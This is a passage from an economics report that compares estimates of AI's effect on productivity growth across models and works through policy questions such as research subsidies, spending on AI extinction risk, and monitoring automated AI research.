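| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 | 49% |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 34% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 | 100% |

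The last column compares the logarithms of the ratios, which add up. Changing only the exposed share raises the lower estimate from 0.07 to 0.21 points, and changing either of the other inputs alone raises it to 0.15 or 0.10. The sum of these increases is less than half of the gap because the inputs are multiplied together.

Exposure is therefore the largest source of disagreement. The 19.9% figure comes from a study of which tasks a language model could make much faster, and the 60% figure comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. The 60% is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two are similar.

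The 23% is an estimate for computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50% because they expect computing costs to fall by 22% a year. Acemoglu estimates the cost saving by averaging two experiments, one with writers and one with customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel add an experiment with programmers and use a later, higher result for customer service.

All four inputs have an elasticity of 1, so a one-at-a-time analysis would rank them equally. The ranges that Aghion and Bunel consider plausible are much more informative. They are 18.5% to 68% for exposure, 23% to 80% for profitability and 27% to 40% for the saving. If the logarithm of each input is uniformly distributed over its range, exposure accounts for 50% of the variance, profitability for 46% and the saving for 5%.

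### Recalculations from 2025 and 2026

Both sets of inputs describe the AI of about 2023. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, estimated from 100,000 conversations that Claude reduces the time a task takes by about 80% on average. If the whole American economy adopted the same models over ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity growth by 1.1.

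This is higher than Aghion and Bunel's estimate because the gain per task is larger, not because AI affects more tasks. An 80% time saving makes work five times as fast, and Anthropic enters the logarithm of 5, or 1.61, in the formula. An extra 18% over ten years requires such savings in only about 11% of work, weighted by wages, compared with a share of 30% in Aghion and Bunel's version and 5% in Acemoglu's.

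The logarithm is itself a structural choice, because it implies a σ of 1 between tasks. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic varied σ within each occupation and also allowed for tasks that Claude fails to complete. Here are the estimates in terms of TFP, using the ratio of 0.6 between TFP and labour productivity from the November calculation:

| Estimate | Extra TFP growth per year |
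|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.1 points |
| Adjusted for failed tasks | 0.6–0.7 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.4–0.5 |
| σ = 0.5 and adjusted for failed tasks | 0.4–0.5 |
| σ = 1.5 | 1.3–1.6 |
| σ = 1, including rare tasks | About 3 |

At σ = 0.5, the calculation is the same as adding up the hours saved. The calculation holds the time spent on each task fixed. If workers could shift time to the tasks that limit their output, the effect on labour productivity at σ = 0.5 would be about 1.2 points instead of 0.7–0.9.

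The choice of which tasks to count has an even larger effect. The main estimate includes only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cut-off Anthropic chose because it reproduced the November result. Lowering the cut-off to 15 almost triples the estimate. As in Acemoglu's dispute with Aghion and Bunel, the result depends most on how much work AI affects.

*Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that also models how industries supply each other, gives 0.25–0.6 points a year, between the two estimates from 2024. A newer version gives 0.3–0.9, according to the abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese blog post by himaginary (2025). Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports it as 0.55% over the whole decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks.

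The inputs already need another update. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that people increasingly give Claude long tasks to do on its own, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how they use AI. An estimate based on these tasks could have a higher exposed share and a different saving.

### Whether AI speeds up research

The shared formula has no ideas equation, so λ and φ have no effect on the result. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this excludes the most important channels from the start. Aghion and Bunel accept this point about their own estimate, and Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel's *Ignore the doomsayers* therefore treats the 0.68 points as a lower bound.

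AI's effect on research, which Acemoglu's formula omits, could be larger than the effect the formula includes. Doubling research effort would raise American TFP by 2.0% after ten years if λ is 0.2 and by 9.7% if λ is 1, according to this report's earlier calculation from the historical record. If AI had the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, it would add 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, three to thirteen times Acemoglu's estimate.

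How long the gain lasts also matters. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. A technology that changes how people invent things can raise growth for much longer.

There are good reasons not to assume a large effect. Aghion and Bunel point out that a list of several million possible new materials is of little use until someone tests them. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as a change in how research is done. In a talk abstract from MS2Discovery, co-author Jonathan Haskel's central estimate is that AI adds at most 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. Both are below Anthropic's figure of 1.8 points, which leaves out research.

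Trammell and Korinek describe two kinds of model in which even fully automated research has a limited effect. In one, experiments must run in sequence, so extra researchers can raise growth only up to a ceiling, and that ceiling matters more than φ. In the other, companies do research for profit, and faster innovation shortens the time before a competitor's product replaces theirs, which discourages further research. This makes the expected length of a company's lead an important parameter.

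### Whether AI can do every task

If people always have to do some tasks, the share of those tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) determine how far output can rise. If machines can do every task, σ no longer limits growth, which then depends mainly on the saving rate and the cost of machines.

Acemoglu's low estimate also depends on this choice. In Lichtenberg's interview, Acemoglu says that very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work. Trammell and Korinek consider what would happen if AGI existed, so their results don't contradict Acemoglu's. The disagreement is about whether and when AGI will arrive.

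Trammell and Korinek also show that machines need not improve for full automation to become profitable. As an economy accumulates capital, wages rise, and at some point a machine that can do a worker's job is worth its price. In their model this happens when

price of the machine < (1−α)/α × capital per worker

Based on the totals in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the US has about $420,000 of capital per worker. With α at one third, a machine that could do everything a worker does would be worth building at any price below about $850,000. At twice that price, it would become worth building after about 35 years of 2% annual growth in capital per worker. In this model, the machine's price determines when full automation happens, but not whether it happens.

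One objection is that the economy keeps creating new tasks. Trammell and Korinek agree that a fixed list of today's tasks may make full automation look closer than it is. But people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

### How investment responds

Some models fix the share of output that people invest, while others, such as GATE, let a planner choose it. When the share is fixed, the saving and depreciation rates can determine whether growth exceeds 30% a year, a looser definition of explosive growth.

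Erdil and Besiroglu give an example in which technology never improves. The economy invests a share s of its output in ordinary capital and AI workers, and output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Combining the price of computing with an estimate of the computation in a human brain gives an estimated cost of $15,000 for an AI worker. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, the economy would have to save its entire output. At GATE's initial rate of hardware progress, chips would improve enough to offset that tenfold increase in about eight years.

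The condition assumes that depreciation is far below 30% a year. With GATE's depreciation rates, 30% for chips and 6.5% for other capital, the same equations give growth of about 9% instead of 30%, and explosive growth requires a saving rate of about 34%. In models where ideas and capital accelerate together, by contrast, depreciation hardly affects the threshold.

When people choose how much to save, risk aversion and the discount rate replace the saving rate s as parameters. A rising return could lead people to save less, since they expect to be richer. Trammell and Korinek show that this can't stop growth from accelerating if machines keep improving and risk aversion stays constant. For lower saving to stop the acceleration, risk aversion would have to rise without limit as people became richer.

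### Who does research, and what is in fixed supply

Research in a model can use people, whose number grows slowly, or machines, which the economy can build. In the second case the ratio λ/β decides whether growth explodes, but the value it has to reach depends on the rest of the model. If K^a is the part of the production function that the economy can accumulate, output becomes infinite at a finite date when

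λ/β > 1 − a

If people still produce the goods, a is the capital share, about one third. The ratio then has to exceed 0.67 if ideas are measured as TFP, or 1 if they multiply labour. If machines produce the goods as well, a rises to 1 minus the share of income going to land and other natural resources. Trammell and Korinek put that share below 5%, so a ratio of 0.05 is enough.

Historical US data give a ratio of 0.14–0.36. That whole range is too low for explosive growth if machines don't make the goods, but high enough if they do. More precise estimates of λ and φ therefore can't settle a disagreement about whether machines will make the goods.

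Land has another effect if machines produce the goods but people still do the research. Long-run output growth then equals TFP growth divided by land's share. If TFP grows by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year when land's share is 5%, and by 10% when it is 10%. Land's share, which most growth models leave out, is then as important as the pace of research.

These results assume that σ between land and other inputs is 1. If σ is lower, natural resources eventually limit output, and growth depends on learning to use them better. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon, because the world uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. But an economy that grew by 30% a year, with energy use growing at the same rate, would use up that margin in about 32 years.

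### Does explosive growth need unlikely parameters?

Almeida, Naudé and Neves Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, conclude that explosive growth would require "very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values". In their main model, general ideas make AI research more productive, and AI makes general research more productive. All the researchers are people. In this report's notation, with g for the growth rate of each stock of ideas:

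g_general = (A_AI × R_general)^λ × A_general^(−β_general)

g_AI = (A_general × R_AI)^λ × A_AI^(−β_AI)

Growth eventually settles at a constant rate if the product of λ/β_general and λ/β_AI is less than 1. Almeida and colleagues set λ at 0.8, β_general at 3.1 and β_AI at 0.4, which gives ratios of about 0.26 and 2 and a product of about 0.52. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, general ideas eventually grow by 1.6% a year and AI by 5.2%.

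The calibration sets β_AI to 0.4, based on the estimates for computer chips by Bloom and colleagues, but the value in that paper is 0.2. With 0.2 the product is 1.03, just enough for explosive growth. The published values of β also assume that λ is 1. Using the corresponding ratios of λ to β, 0.32 and 5, raises the product to 1.6, so the values in the calibration's own source produce explosive growth.

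That doesn't make an explosion likely. The model assumes that 1% more general knowledge makes every AI researcher 1% more productive, and Almeida and colleagues offer no estimate of this effect. If the effect were half as strong, the product would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. The chip estimate may also be too high for AI algorithms, for the reasons given in the section on research returns.

Another of their three models gives almost the opposite result. It lets λ rise with the logarithm of the stock of AI, and growth then increases without limit whenever the number of researchers keeps growing. This needs no unusual parameter values, only a different equation. (It also makes λ depend on the units in which AI is measured.)

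The forecasts for a shrinking population contain a more basic error. The paper reports that if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, the stock of general ideas eventually shrinks by 1.6% a year. The ideas equation can't produce a decline, because the number of new ideas is never negative. Growth would instead approach zero, and the stock of ideas would stop rising.

Contrary to Almeida and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth. The two conclusions are about different kinds of AI, since Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can replace people in most or all work, whereas Almeida and colleagues set AGI aside as science fiction.

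### A fair comparison

A fair comparison starts by fitting every model to the same facts, such as past TFP growth, the growth of research effort and the capital share. Almeida and colleagues combine a λ of 0.8 with a β based on a λ of 1, which lowers the ratio for the American economy from 0.32 to 0.26. This mismatch accounts for part of the difference between their results and those of other models.

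The models also have to report the same outcome at the same date. A table of forecasts by Cunningham (2025) lists Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.68–1.3%, but the 0.68 is for TFP, while the 1.3 is for labour productivity, which normally grows faster, and comes from a separate comparison with the spread of electricity in Europe. Dates matter just as much. For the end of this century, the long-run formula of Almeida and colleagues gives slightly negative growth in both general and AI ideas, while their simulation of the path to the long run gives 2.6% for general ideas and 9.0% for AI ideas.

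The modeller can then switch one assumption at a time. This table does so for long-run growth in income per person, with research effort and population growing by 1% a year without automation, a capital share of one third, and a land share of 5% once machines produce the goods:

| What machines do | λ/β = 0.14 | λ/β = 0.25 | λ/β = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither all production nor all research | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
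| All research | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| All production | 1.8% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Both | Explosive | Explosive | Explosive |

Automating production raises growth about tenfold, far more than varying λ/β across its whole range. Automating research alone has a smaller effect than the uncertainty about λ/β. Only the two together make growth explosive, so a modeller who changed one assumption at a time would miss the most important result. Five yes-or-no assumptions give 32 combinations, few enough to run them all.

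Over ten years, the ranking can differ. The next table converts results from several models into output relative to a 2% growth trend. For the TFP estimates, the conversion assumes that ordinary capital grows with output.

| Model | AI speeds up research | AI can do every task | Investment | Output after ten years | Parameters to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | No | No | Follows TFP | +1% | Exposed tasks, profitability |
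| Aghion and Bunel | No | No | Follows TFP | +10% | Exposed tasks, profitability |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | No | No | Follows TFP | +20% | Which tasks count, σ |
| Jones and Tonetti, simplified | Yes | Almost | Fixed share | +1% | Automation rate, σ |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, constant technology | No | Yes | Fixed share | 11 times trend | Cost of an AI worker, saving, depreciation |
| GATE | Only research on AI | Yes | Planner chooses | Over 6 times trend | Training requirements, research returns |
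| Davidson and colleagues | Yes | Modeller chooses the share | Fixed share | Infinite within six years | Software returns, initial pace |

The ten years begin when each model's AI becomes available, so each row has a different start date. The GATE figure assumes that growth stays at 23% a year, the rate Potlogea and Ho report for 2027.

Acemoglu's formula and Jones and Tonetti's model give nearly the same result after ten years, although growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually reaches 19% a year. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ tenfold, although both use the same equations. For a ten-year budget, measuring how many tasks AI affects may therefore be more useful than choosing between theories of research. The choice of theory matters more for a forecast to 2100.

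### Data that could distinguish the models

A bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon is useful because it has a single outcome and a fixed date. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity outside farming and government grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. But the result won't identify the right model, because productivity can rise for reasons other than AI.

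Even the figures for a single year are hard to interpret. A February 2026 revision cut the estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson took this as evidence that AI is raising productivity, since output kept growing, while another economist, Torsten Slok, saw no sign of AI in the data. The revision amounts to about 0.25% of the workforce, so it can raise measured productivity growth by at most a quarter of a percentage point, which is more than three times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's yearly effect.

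In a survey of firms that the economist Nick Bloom presented at Princeton (2026), 91% said AI had not affected their productivity over the past three years. On average, firms thought AI had raised their sales by 0.24% over that period, or 0.08% a year, and expected it to add 2.25% over the next three years, or 0.75% a year. The past rate is close to Acemoglu's forecast, and the expected rate is close to Aghion and Bunel's. Those forecasts are for TFP rather than sales, but repeating the survey in 2029 would show which rate was more accurate.

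Labour's share of income could help distinguish automated production from automated research. Trammell and Korinek expect it to fall towards zero if machines can replace people in making most goods and services, but to stay positive if machines replace only researchers. In data up to 2025, they find no acceleration in growth, no surge in information technology's share of capital and at most a modest rise in capital's share of income.

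This is evidence that machines have not yet become good substitutes for labour in production. It is much weaker evidence against an explosion that begins in AI research, because models of such an explosion predict little change in the national accounts until shortly before it happens. To test these models, economists need figures from AI companies on research input and the pace of progress.

The share of income going to owners of natural resources is the figure to watch for signs that land or energy will limit growth. In Trammell and Korinek's models, growth doesn't begin to slow until that share has risen well above its present level, so if the share stayed flat during a boom, that would suggest the limit is still some way off.

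## Whether policy conclusions survive changes in the parameters

A parameter with a high elasticity is not necessarily a good target for policy. In the small growth model, raising the saving rate by a tenth increases long-run income by 4.9% at any starting rate. If people initially save 20% of output, their long-run consumption also rises. If they initially save 40%, it falls by 2.1%, because their saving increases by more than their income.

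A policy's effect on growth also depends on how far it moves the parameter. If faster grid connections raised capital formation efficiency (ξ) by 2%, the growth rate would rise by 0.9%, based on the preprint's elasticity of 0.47. A research programme that raised base AI efficiency by 10% would raise it by 3.1%, even though growth is less sensitive to that parameter. The programme would be the better choice unless it cost more than three times as much as the grid connections.

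*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* bases its policy advice on its ranking, which doesn't measure how far any policy would move ξ or φ, or what the policy would cost. The baseline model also fixes the path of AI investment in advance, so it can't show whether a subsidy would increase investment or just pay for what companies would have built anyway.

### A subsidy argument recalculated

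The preprint also makes a direct case for subsidising AI research, which is that society gains more from it than the companies that pay for it. The part of this gap that comes from knowledge spillovers is

social return / private return = 1 + φ/(1−φ) × 1/(1 + ρ/g)

Here ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits lose value, and g is the growth rate of ideas. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* assumes that g is twice ρ and sets φ at 0.9, which it calls standard in the literature. Its own calibration uses 0.52. The choice makes a large difference:

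| φ | Origin of the value | Ratio if g = 2ρ | Ratio if g = ρ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The preprint's subsidy argument | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | Average of many studies; computer chips | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.52 | The preprint's calibration | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0 | Old ideas neither help nor hinder | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −2 | Jones's reading of American data | 0.6 | 0.8 |

At φ = −2, the formula implies that companies do too much research. Each discovery makes later ones harder to find, and a company has no reason to take that into account.

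The preprint then adds 0.30 because AI improves itself and 0.25 for the chance of crossing an automation threshold, for a total of 2.15. That total includes only 0.60 for spillovers, although φ = 0.9 gives 6.0, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. The correct total is 7.55 at φ = 0.9 and 2.27 at φ = 0.52. At φ = −2, the 0.25 no longer applies, because AI would have to do more than 100% of research to cross the threshold. The total is then 0.86, which would justify a tax.

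A separate problem with the recommended subsidy, 40% of the cost of AI research, is that it shrinks as spillovers grow. The preprint calculates it as 1 minus the share of value that companies capture (0.3) minus spillovers (0.3). If spillovers instead add 0.3 to the value of research, companies capture 0.3 out of 1.3, and the subsidy that closes the gap is 77%. The ratio of 2.15 implies a third figure, 53%.

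The formula also leaves out most of the usual reasons for subsidising research. At φ = 0 it gives no case for a subsidy, even if competitors copy every discovery the next day. It omits customers' gains from better products, which strengthen the case for a subsidy. It also omits duplicated work and the profits a new product takes from an old one, which weaken the case.

### What research returns to society

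In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) compare the whole economy's spending on research with its growth, rather than adding up spillovers one by one. The United States spends about 2.7% of GDP on research and development, and income per person grows by 1.8% a year. If one year's research makes income permanently 1.8% higher, the gain is worth 36% of a year's GDP at a discount rate of 5%. Dividing this by the 2.7% spent gives $13.3 of benefit per dollar.

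This method accounts for failed projects, duplication and business that firms take from each other, because GDP growth is net of all three. But it attributes all growth to research. Counting the cost of the extra capital that growth requires lowers the estimated benefit to $4.0 per dollar spent, while assuming a ten-year delay before research produces benefits lowers it to $8.1. Including health gains, benefits to other countries and product improvements missing from price statistics would raise the estimate.

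A subsidy pays for additional research, which may be less productive than the average. In the notation used here, with r as the discount rate, the result of Jones and Summers is

marginal benefit = average benefit × λ / (1 + (λ−φ) g/r)

When λ is set for each value of φ so that the model still reproduces past growth, the marginal benefit falls from $11.4 per dollar at φ = −0.75 to $3.7 at φ = 0.75. A higher φ weakens the case for a subsidy here because fitting the same history then requires a lower λ. In the preprint, a higher φ strengthens the case.

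Jones and Summers assume that research effort grows by 2% a year, like the American labour force. Measured research effort has grown by about 5%, which lowers the ratio λ/(1−φ). With the range that the American record supports for ideas that multiply labour, their formula gives:

| λ/(1−φ) | Marginal benefit per dollar if λ = 0.2 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | $2.5 | $4.9 |
| 0.38 | $3.0 | $6.8 |
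| 0.54 | $3.2 | $8.0 |

Every entry is above $1, and the lowest is still about $1.2 after including a ten-year delay and the cost of extra capital. The case for supporting research in general therefore holds across the whole range of λ and φ, although the right amount of support depends on their values. The conclusion is more sensitive to the assumption that research causes nearly all growth. In the least favourable case, benefits exceed costs only if research accounts for at least about 80% of growth.

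Evidence that doesn't depend on φ supports the same conclusion. Jones and Summers cite a study by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that used changes in tax incentives to estimate that research returns 21% to the firm doing it and 55% to society.

AI research may differ from average research. *Artificial Intelligence, Knowledge Spillovers, and Growth*, by Bao, Yang and colleagues, presents a model in which AI strengthens spillovers and can reduce the share of workers in research, so markets underinvest in research even more. Subsidies can offset this in the model. But AI research may also create dangers for people outside the companies doing it, and a calculation based on GDP growth leaves those out.

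### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his model, consumption per person grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, but adopting AI carries a one-time risk that everyone dies.

The policy conclusions depend on relative risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. Jones assumes that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. The table shows the highest acceptable risk. The first row applies Jones's formula to 4% growth, and the other rows are Jones's results.

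| Effect of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% growth | 12% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, replacing 4% growth with infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by less than five percentage points. At 10% growth, lowering γ from 2 to about 1 raises it by 30 percentage points. The decision therefore depends less on whether growth explodes than on γ, which reflects how much people value becoming very rich. At 10% growth, GATE's default γ of 1.45 gives an acceptable risk of about 11%.

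Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because they offset the risk of death directly, whereas the value of extra consumption has an upper limit. They also reverse the effect of a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more people live to enjoy the longer lives.

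Jones compares only two options, adopting AI now or never. An online commentary, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's work to include a pause for safety research. If a ten-year pause halved the risk, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, immediate adoption would be best only when the risk was below 2.7%. Between 2.7% and about 8%, it would be best to wait and then adopt, and above that, never to adopt. In Jones's original comparison, immediate adoption would be the better option at any risk up to 4.9%.

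The conclusion about whether to slow AI therefore reverses within the range of values that people hold. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in a later paper, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Both estimates are above the cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2 and below it at γ = 1.01.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

The later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that companies will develop AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and safety spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then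 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations.

The important parameters in this calculation are the size of the risk, the share that spending can remove, and how effective the spending is. The calculation does not use λ, φ, σ or ξ, which are central to most AI growth models. Halving the risk lowers optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP, and reducing the removable share from 50% to 20% lowers it to 5.9%. No single change that Jones tries lowers it below 5%.

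When Jones varies the parameters together in 10 million random draws, however, the best budget is zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, or roughly when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and willingness to pay is the value of removing that risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives approximately 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the exact figure is 4.2. Halving the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness alone leaves the exact figure above 1, but cutting all three by 40% lowers it to 0.8. Varying one parameter at a time therefore makes the recommendation look more robust than it is.

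The average of the best budgets across the draws is 8.1% of GDP, but a government has to choose one budget before it knows which draw is right. If the danger comes after ten years and the other ranges are Jones's, the budget with the highest expected benefit is about 12% of GDP. It is higher than the average because spending too little forgoes a large benefit in the draws where safety work is effective.

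Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, so these percentages can't be used to set a budget. The model also leaves out the time it takes to train people to do the work. But the conclusion that some spending is worthwhile doesn't depend on concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley reach the same conclusion about catastrophic risks in general, using standard cost-benefit analysis.

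### Supporting or taxing AI investment

The effect of a subsidy for data centres or chips depends on how much capacity the additional money buys, which can be much less than the average dollar buys. When new chips add 113% to the stock in a year under GATE's milder cost curve, total spending buys 39% of the capacity it would buy at normal prices. The last dollar buys only 22%, because each additional order also raises the price of the other chips. A subsidy that adds a lot of capacity in a slow year may therefore mostly raise prices during a boom.

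The preprint recommends against taxing AI capital. It relies on the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem, according to which governments should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods. The theorem assumes that the government can set its other taxes freely and that buyers pay for any harm the goods cause. A sensitivity analysis of φ or ξ cannot test these assumptions.

A small risk of extinction would be enough to overturn the case for a subsidy. If a year of American data-centre investment raised that risk by 0.01 percentage points, the harm would be $1,000 per person at Jones's value of life, or about $340 billion nationally. Furman puts the investment at $840 billion a year, so the harm would be about 40 cents per dollar invested, enough to cancel a 40% subsidy. Nobody can measure a risk that small, so even the choice between a subsidy and a tax is uncertain. Jones raises the possibility of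 taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

### Monitoring automated research

Requiring AI companies to report how fast their software improves and how much computing power their AI researchers use is easier to justify than slowing the companies down. The benefit of monitoring depends on the returns to software research, the share of research that AI does and the initial pace of progress. If the returns are too low for progress to accelerate, reporting is a small burden and still helps economists estimate λ. If the returns are high, the reports may be the only early sign that progress is accelerating.

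How often companies should report depends on the pace of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden give a 41% chance that three years of progress could happen in four months, in which case the entire acceleration could happen between annual reports. The reports should also cover chip design, since hardware research has the largest weight in the threshold for explosive growth.

Monitoring is worthwhile over most of the plausible range of parameter values if someone can act on the results. A mandatory slowdown needs stronger evidence because it delays the benefits if the danger turns out to be small.

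### A falling share for labour

The case for policies to address a falling labour share depends on σ and on whether AI can eventually do every task. According to Trammell and Korinek, making it easier for capital to replace labour typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. But if σ stays below 1 and AI takes over no new tasks, cheaper computing raises labour's share, because human work becomes the scarce input.

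Suppose labour's share fell from 65% to 45%. Total wages would still rise if output grew by more than 44%. If the government taxed wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, its revenue would fall from 24.8% to 21.8% of GDP, and it would need 14% more output to collect the same amount. Output growth between 14% and 44% would therefore raise tax revenue but leave total wages lower than before.

Large permanent transfers introduced now would be premature if labour's share held steady. A law that increased payments to households and taxes on capital income only after the share had fallen by a set amount would avoid most of the cost of acting too early. Such a rule suits both high and low values of σ, although its thresholds and tax rates would still need testing.

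### Official scenarios

Official forecasts usually describe what AI could do for growth rather than test a policy. In the speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), compares AI with electricity and the internet. Canepa's *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* reports Lane's estimate of a gain of more than 4 percentage points over the next decade, which a prolonged energy shock could reduce. Spread evenly, the gain is about 0.4 percentage points a year.

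Lane expects the gain to vary widely with the speed of adoption. If the gain were 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 0.4, output after ten years would be about 3% lower than expected. An error of that size matters less for interest rates, which the ECB can change at its next meeting, than for power stations, which take a decade to build.

The World Bank's June 2026 scenarios depend on how large the gains from AI are and how widely they spread. According to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*, the Bank expects the world's potential growth to average about 2.2% a year this decade, down from 2.8% in the 2010s and 3.6% in the 2000s. AI would have to add 0.6 points to restore the 2010s rate and 1.4 points to restore the 2000s rate. If capital grows with output, this requires about 0.4 or 0.9 points of extra TFP growth, respectively. Aghion and Bunel's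 estimate of 0.68 points would be enough to restore the 2010s rate if it applied worldwide, but Acemoglu's 0.07 would not be enough to restore either rate. A finance minister who counts on AI to restore past growth is therefore assuming gains much larger than Acemoglu's estimate.

The IMF's *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (2026) comes closer to a policy test because it compares measures, including regulatory reform and investment in skills. A ranking of these measures is robust only if it holds when σ and the speed of adoption change. Training is worth more when AI makes skilled workers more productive than when it replaces them. Regulatory reform can speed up adoption in both cases, but it may do harm if the rules it removes were preventing accidents. Comparing the two measures also requires a common unit, such as the productivity gain per pound of public money.

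### Finding where a decision flips

A ministry choosing between data centres and research grants can test the decision directly. Suppose it has $10 billion to spend. Based on the middle row of the table of research benefits, grants return about $3 per dollar if λ is 0.2 and $7 if it is 1, or $5 on average if both are equally likely. Suppose also that data-centre subsidies return $2 per dollar if businesses adopt AI slowly and $9 if they adopt it quickly. (The data-centre figures are invented.)

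The ministry first looks for the switching value, the probability of fast adoption above which data centres are a better choice than grants. If grants return $5 per dollar, the switching value is 43%. It falls to 14% if λ is 0.2 and rises to 71% if λ is 1.

The next step is to judge how likely the parameter is to be on each side of the switching value. If the ministry puts the chance of fast adoption at 30%, grants have the higher expected benefit. It should also calculate its regret, the benefit it would lose by not having made the best choice for what actually happens:

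| Choice | Benefit if adoption is slow | Benefit if adoption is fast | Expected benefit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| Data centres | $20 billion | $90 billion | $41 billion | $30 billion |
| Half each | $35 billion | $70 billion | $45.5 billion | $20 billion |

Compared with grants, splitting the money halves the largest regret but reduces the expected benefit by $4.5 billion. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the ministry trusts its 30% estimate. The regret calculation doesn't use probabilities, so one far-fetched scenario can determine the result.

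The ministry can also calculate what better information would be worth. If it could learn the speed of adoption before choosing, it would pick grants 70% of the time and data centres 30% of the time, for an expected benefit of $62 billion, which makes that knowledge worth $12 billion. A survey that predicted the speed correctly four times out of five would be worth $5.4 billion, about as much as learning λ exactly ($5.5 billion).

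A more precise estimate of a parameter that scales both returns equally would be worth nothing for this decision.
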